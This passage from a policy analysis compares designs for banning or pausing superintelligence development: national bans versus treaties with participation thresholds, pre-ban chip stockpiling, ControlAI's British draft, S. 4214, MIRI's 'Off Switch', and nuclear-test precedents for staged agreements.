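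A state that left the treaty to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed. They suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. Members would have to install these while they still trusted one another enough to do so, and a hacker who gained control of the switches could disable much of the world's AI.

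A country with only a national ban would have no such obligations. It could repeal the ban by an ordinary vote, without notice, and keep all its chips. Rival governments would know this, so even those that wanted to stop might keep their own programmes ready in case the ban did not last.

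## Which measures take effect before the treaty

A country with a national ban can choose which of its own measures take effect first, but not when other countries join the treaty. The order affects how much AI work moves abroad, and some of that work can move before any measure applies.

### Moves made before a ban starts

Once a legislature begins to debate a ban, a developer can ship chips abroad, open foreign sites or speed up its next training run while doing so is still legal. Climate economists call a similar effect the "green paradox", in which owners of coal and oil may extract more now if they expect a tax or a ban later. Chip buyers have already behaved this way. In August 2023, China's largest internet companies reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they expected tighter American export controls, which came that October.

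Companies can do a lot of training with a few months' notice. ControlAI's British draft would take effect three months after becoming law, and in that time 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete three runs of 10^26 operations each. The American pause would start immediately, but companies learn about a bill long before it passes. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced this one on 3 September, almost three weeks before its introduction, so companies had had three months to prepare by early December.

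A measure that takes effect immediately works best against projects that take a long time to finish. Under S. 4214, the U.S. Senate bill on data centres, construction could not "commence or proceed" after enactment, so a company would gain little by breaking ground early on a site it could not complete. But hardware already moved abroad would stay there.

ControlAI's draft contains two powers that could stop a developer from moving its equipment while officials investigate. A suspension notice could halt an activity if ministers reasonably believed that the developer was likely to break the law, and a preservation notice could forbid the developer to dispose of relevant equipment or data. But both powers would start on the same day as the ban, as would the power to issue emergency directions. Parliament could fix this by bringing both powers, and the duties they protect, into force as soon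 as the bill became law.

Legislators could also require companies to report moves they made before the law took effect. Even if a new law cannot punish a company for shipping chips last year, it can make the company disclose where those chips are now. Neither the British draft nor the summary by Sanders and Casar includes such a duty. The plan by Scher and colleagues comes closest, because officials would collect several years of past sales records from chip and server manufacturers. A buyer who shipped chips abroad early would still appear in those records.

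Their agreement also makes it less useful to rush a model, because it would sharply limit further training of models that predate it. However, the developer could keep running the model, and nobody could legally train a better one, so the agreement might even strengthen the incentive to finish a large training run before it takes effect. The American bill would remove much of the benefit of finishing early if, as Reason reported, it prohibits even possessing systems with certain dangerous abilities.

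### ControlAI's case for treating inputs differently

ControlAI supports banning superintelligence in one country but opposes limiting its inputs there alone. Leahy and Alfour explain why in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a 2026 essay for the organisation. In their view, nobody can control superintelligence, so a country that gives it up loses nothing of value. But armies, scientists and software companies all use chips, data centres and existing AI models. A country that restricted these "precursors" on its own would, they argue, weaken itself and have to hope that its rivals followed.

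They therefore want limits on precursors to come from international agreements that take effect only once a "critical mass" of countries has joined, though they do not say how many. Members could then put pressure on non-members, for example with export controls on countries that build data centres above a certain size, or tariffs on those that automate too much of their economy.

Leahy and Alfour also argue that a ban on new American data centres would not achieve its aim, because companies could spend the money on better algorithms or build in the United Arab Emirates or China instead. They cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI employee, that training a model equivalent to GPT-2 once cost about $43,000 and now costs $73, although cheaper computing accounts for part of that fall. The objection about algorithms applies to any limit on hardware, but the one about moving abroad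 applies less to S. 4214, because its export ban would keep new American hardware out of most of the countries where a company might build.

It is hard for a law to separate superintelligence from its precursors, because a ban that stops the work in time has to cover some of the steps towards it. ControlAI's own British draft would monitor compute without capping it, in line with the essay's argument, but would ban automated AI research and work on hacking skills from the start. The essay gives the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of what makes precursors strategically valuable.

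A British ban would involve some of the unilateral sacrifice that ControlAI advises Americans against. This does not flatly contradict that advice, because the essay's argument covers only compute and AI systems already in circulation. Britain also has less frontier development to lose than the United States. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the page that introduces the draft, presents the domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement.

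### A short pause as leverage

S. 4214 reverses ControlAI's sequence by restricting inputs immediately and using export rules to press other countries. A third design would pause training for a limited time and use that time to negotiate. MIRI imagines this pause following a "warning shot", an AI disaster that convinces governments of the danger. The pause would also give governments time to prepare a longer moratorium.

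Governments would need many of the tools for enforcing a halt before the treaty takes effect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the longer report behind MIRI's summary, recommends first building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. Governments could build it without agreeing that a halt is necessary. A country that paused without it would struggle to prove that its companies had stopped, and would find it even harder to check on its rivals.

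Appendix B of *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes a pause in more detail. The US government would ask companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 operations. Officials would urge other countries to take similar steps and warn that the American pause might end if they refused. Few developers could reach that limit quickly, since it would take 100,000 H100-equivalents 290 days, so a six-month pause would give most of them little reason to move elsewhere. For the same reason, the pause would be only a small concession to a rival.

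A rival also might not believe that a government so afraid of superintelligence would carry out its threat to resume. A rival that is behind benefits from long talks. If Scher and colleagues are right about the American lead, a Chinese company could close it during a six-month pause, but in Gan's model of how followers learn from leaders, about two months of the lead would remain.

Nuclear testing provides precedents for one country's pause being ignored and for it being matched. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped its tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. It stopped again in October 1991, and a year later Congress imposed a nine-month American moratorium, which President Bill Clinton extended. The Cold War was ending by then, which may explain the second American response better than the Soviet pause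 does.

### The same two years under each design

This comparison is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the United States acts alone in month 1 and that Chinese developers need six months to reach the current American frontier. The stock of 4.8 million H100-equivalents outside the United States grows 3.3-fold a year unless exports stop. In one version, China joins in month 6, which meets the participation threshold in the first design. In the other, no other country joins.

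| Design | Illegal in the US from month 1 | What can still move | If China joins in month 6 | If nobody joins by month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence now, limit inputs later | Building superintelligence, and work intended to lead to it | Staff, methods and new chips | Limits on compute start in both countries | The US ban continues, with about 52 million H100-equivalents abroad |
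| Restrict inputs now | Building data centres, and exporting AI hardware to countries without comparable laws | Staff, methods and work on rented foreign chips | American exports to China resume | American companies still train on their existing chips |
| Pause for six months | Training runs above a set limit | A few runs on rented foreign chips | A joint pause replaces the national one | The race resumed in month 6, with little or no American lead |

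The first design stops the most dangerous American work but leaves foreign compute free to grow. If China joined in month 6, about 5.6 million H100-equivalents would be outside the two countries when the limits began, compared with about 34 million if it joined in month 24. If it never joined, its developers could be 18 months past today's frontier by then, assuming they advanced as fast as the Americans would have.

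The United States could reduce this growth without giving up any of its own compute by registering its chips and controlling their export from month 1. Leahy and Alfour's objection does not apply to these measures because it concerns a country's own capacity. Chip companies would, however, lose sales.

The second design gives developers the least reason to leave because training stays legal at home, but that is also its main weakness. The United States would still have about 12.3 million H100-equivalents, and 1% of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 24 days. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after two years the same chips would do as much as nine times as many chips do now. China's joining could backfire, since it would regain access to American chips. To prevent that, the comparable laws would have to include the same freeze on construction.

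Most companies would probably wait out the six-month pause in the third design, because six months is too short to build a data centre abroad. They might behave differently if they expected the government to keep extending the pause, since that would turn it into an open-ended ban and give them time to move.

### How the two phased plans handle the gap

*A Narrow Path* leaves enforcement to national regulators until Phase 1 creates international institutions. In Phase 0, these regulators could shut down training runs, revoke licences permanently and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. Even if countries agreed on common limits during this phase, each would have to trust the others' regulators to enforce them.

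A critic who tested Phase 0 against China's political system doubted that it would work there. The plan calls for regulators who are adequately independent of political decisions, but Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and face pressure from local governments and favoured companies. Local officials also benefit from growth and investment. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A province might similarly protect an AI company it regarded as its champion. Provinces could thus become permissive jurisdictions even after China had formally adopted the ban, much as some remote provinces did for bitcoin miners.

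The critic also said a laboratory could train several models below the licensing threshold and merge them into a more capable one. This could happen in any country, but the critic thought internal oversight at Chinese companies was less likely to catch it.

The critic proposed requiring competence and outside verification instead of relying on independence. China's civil nuclear industry already works this way, with international inspectors alongside regulators that belong to the state. A treaty could also offer local authorities equipment and training, which would let foreign experts see what was happening without accusing anyone.

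The most important criticism is that *A Narrow Path* deals with the risk of states breaking away in Phase 1, by which time China may have less reason to cooperate. Losing trade would hurt China's AI industry while it depends on foreign chips, but that threat will matter much less once China can make enough advanced chips itself. The critic therefore wanted incentives for governments from the start, including access to chips and a share of the profits from safe AI. The critic also thought the United States might currently be the larger obstacle to a treaty.

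Scher and colleagues avoid part of this problem by delaying the restrictions. They describe six stages as one possible path, without dates:

- Stage One: the American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and their governments begin tracking AI hardware.
- Stage Two: the two governments exchange confidential yearly reports on powerful systems and give each other notice of large training runs.
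- Stage Three: they negotiate the limits and test ways to verify them.
- Stage Four: the agreement and its limits take effect.
- Stages Five and Six: researchers work out how to build superintelligence safely, and the world then applies what they have learned.

Companies would have no ban to escape during the first three stages, so there would be no arbitrage in the strict sense. But they would know a ban was coming, and negotiations over a cap of 10^24 operations could give them years to finish larger runs and move chips to countries unlikely to join. The notices in Stage Two would reveal a rush but not stop it. Negotiators could add a temporary halt on large runs while they talked, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did with nuclear tests in 1958. The testing halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union broke it.

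The agreement also could not work as designed unless both the United States and China had joined, because every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

### Would every country wait for the others?

The usual objection to participation thresholds is that each country may wait for the rest. This would happen if, for example, there were five countries and each one that limited its compute gave all five a benefit worth 3 but lost 10 itself. A country that acted alone would have a net loss of 7, so none would act.

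If the limits start only when four countries have signed, the first three risk nothing by signing. The fourth gains 2 by joining, because four benefits of 3 are worth 12 and the cost is 10, while refusing would leave it with nothing. But the fifth gets 12 if it stays out and only 5 if it joins. Every country would therefore like to be the fifth, so each has a reason to wait. Members could remove this incentive by imposing a penalty worth more than 7 on the country that stays out. They could also raise the threshold to five, but then any country could block the agreement.

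If the threshold named both the United States and China, neither could hope to be the fifth country in an AI treaty. A threshold based only on compute might not have this effect. The United States has 72% of the world's compute and China has about 10%, so a treaty with a 75% threshold could take effect without China. Only a threshold above 90% would guarantee that China had joined, and it would also require nearly every other country with many chips to join.

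Requiring particular countries to join before a treaty takes effect can delay or block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took more than seven years to take effect, partly because it needed Russia's ratification once the United States had refused to ratify it. The Paris climate agreement passed a similar threshold in less than a year, but it let each country set its own target. Governments join more quickly when an agreement requires less of them, and limits on frontier AI would require a lot.

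S. 4214 cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying in 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as being "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. A participation threshold would let governments with the same view commit without going first. It would not persuade a government that wants to win the AI race, which could praise the treaty without ratifying it.

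MIRI fears that reluctance could spread from one country to the next. It expects major economies to join early and pay for most of the initial monitoring, the cost most likely to deter smaller countries. MIRI also says its draft would require members only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others, not to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves.

The test-ban treaty also shows that some measures can begin before enough countries have joined for a treaty to take effect. Its signatories built a worldwide network of monitoring stations while the treaty was not in force, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Governments could register chips and exchange notices of large training runs before enough of them had agreed to any limits. This would show them how much compute was moving abroad in the meantime, although it would not stop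 a training run.
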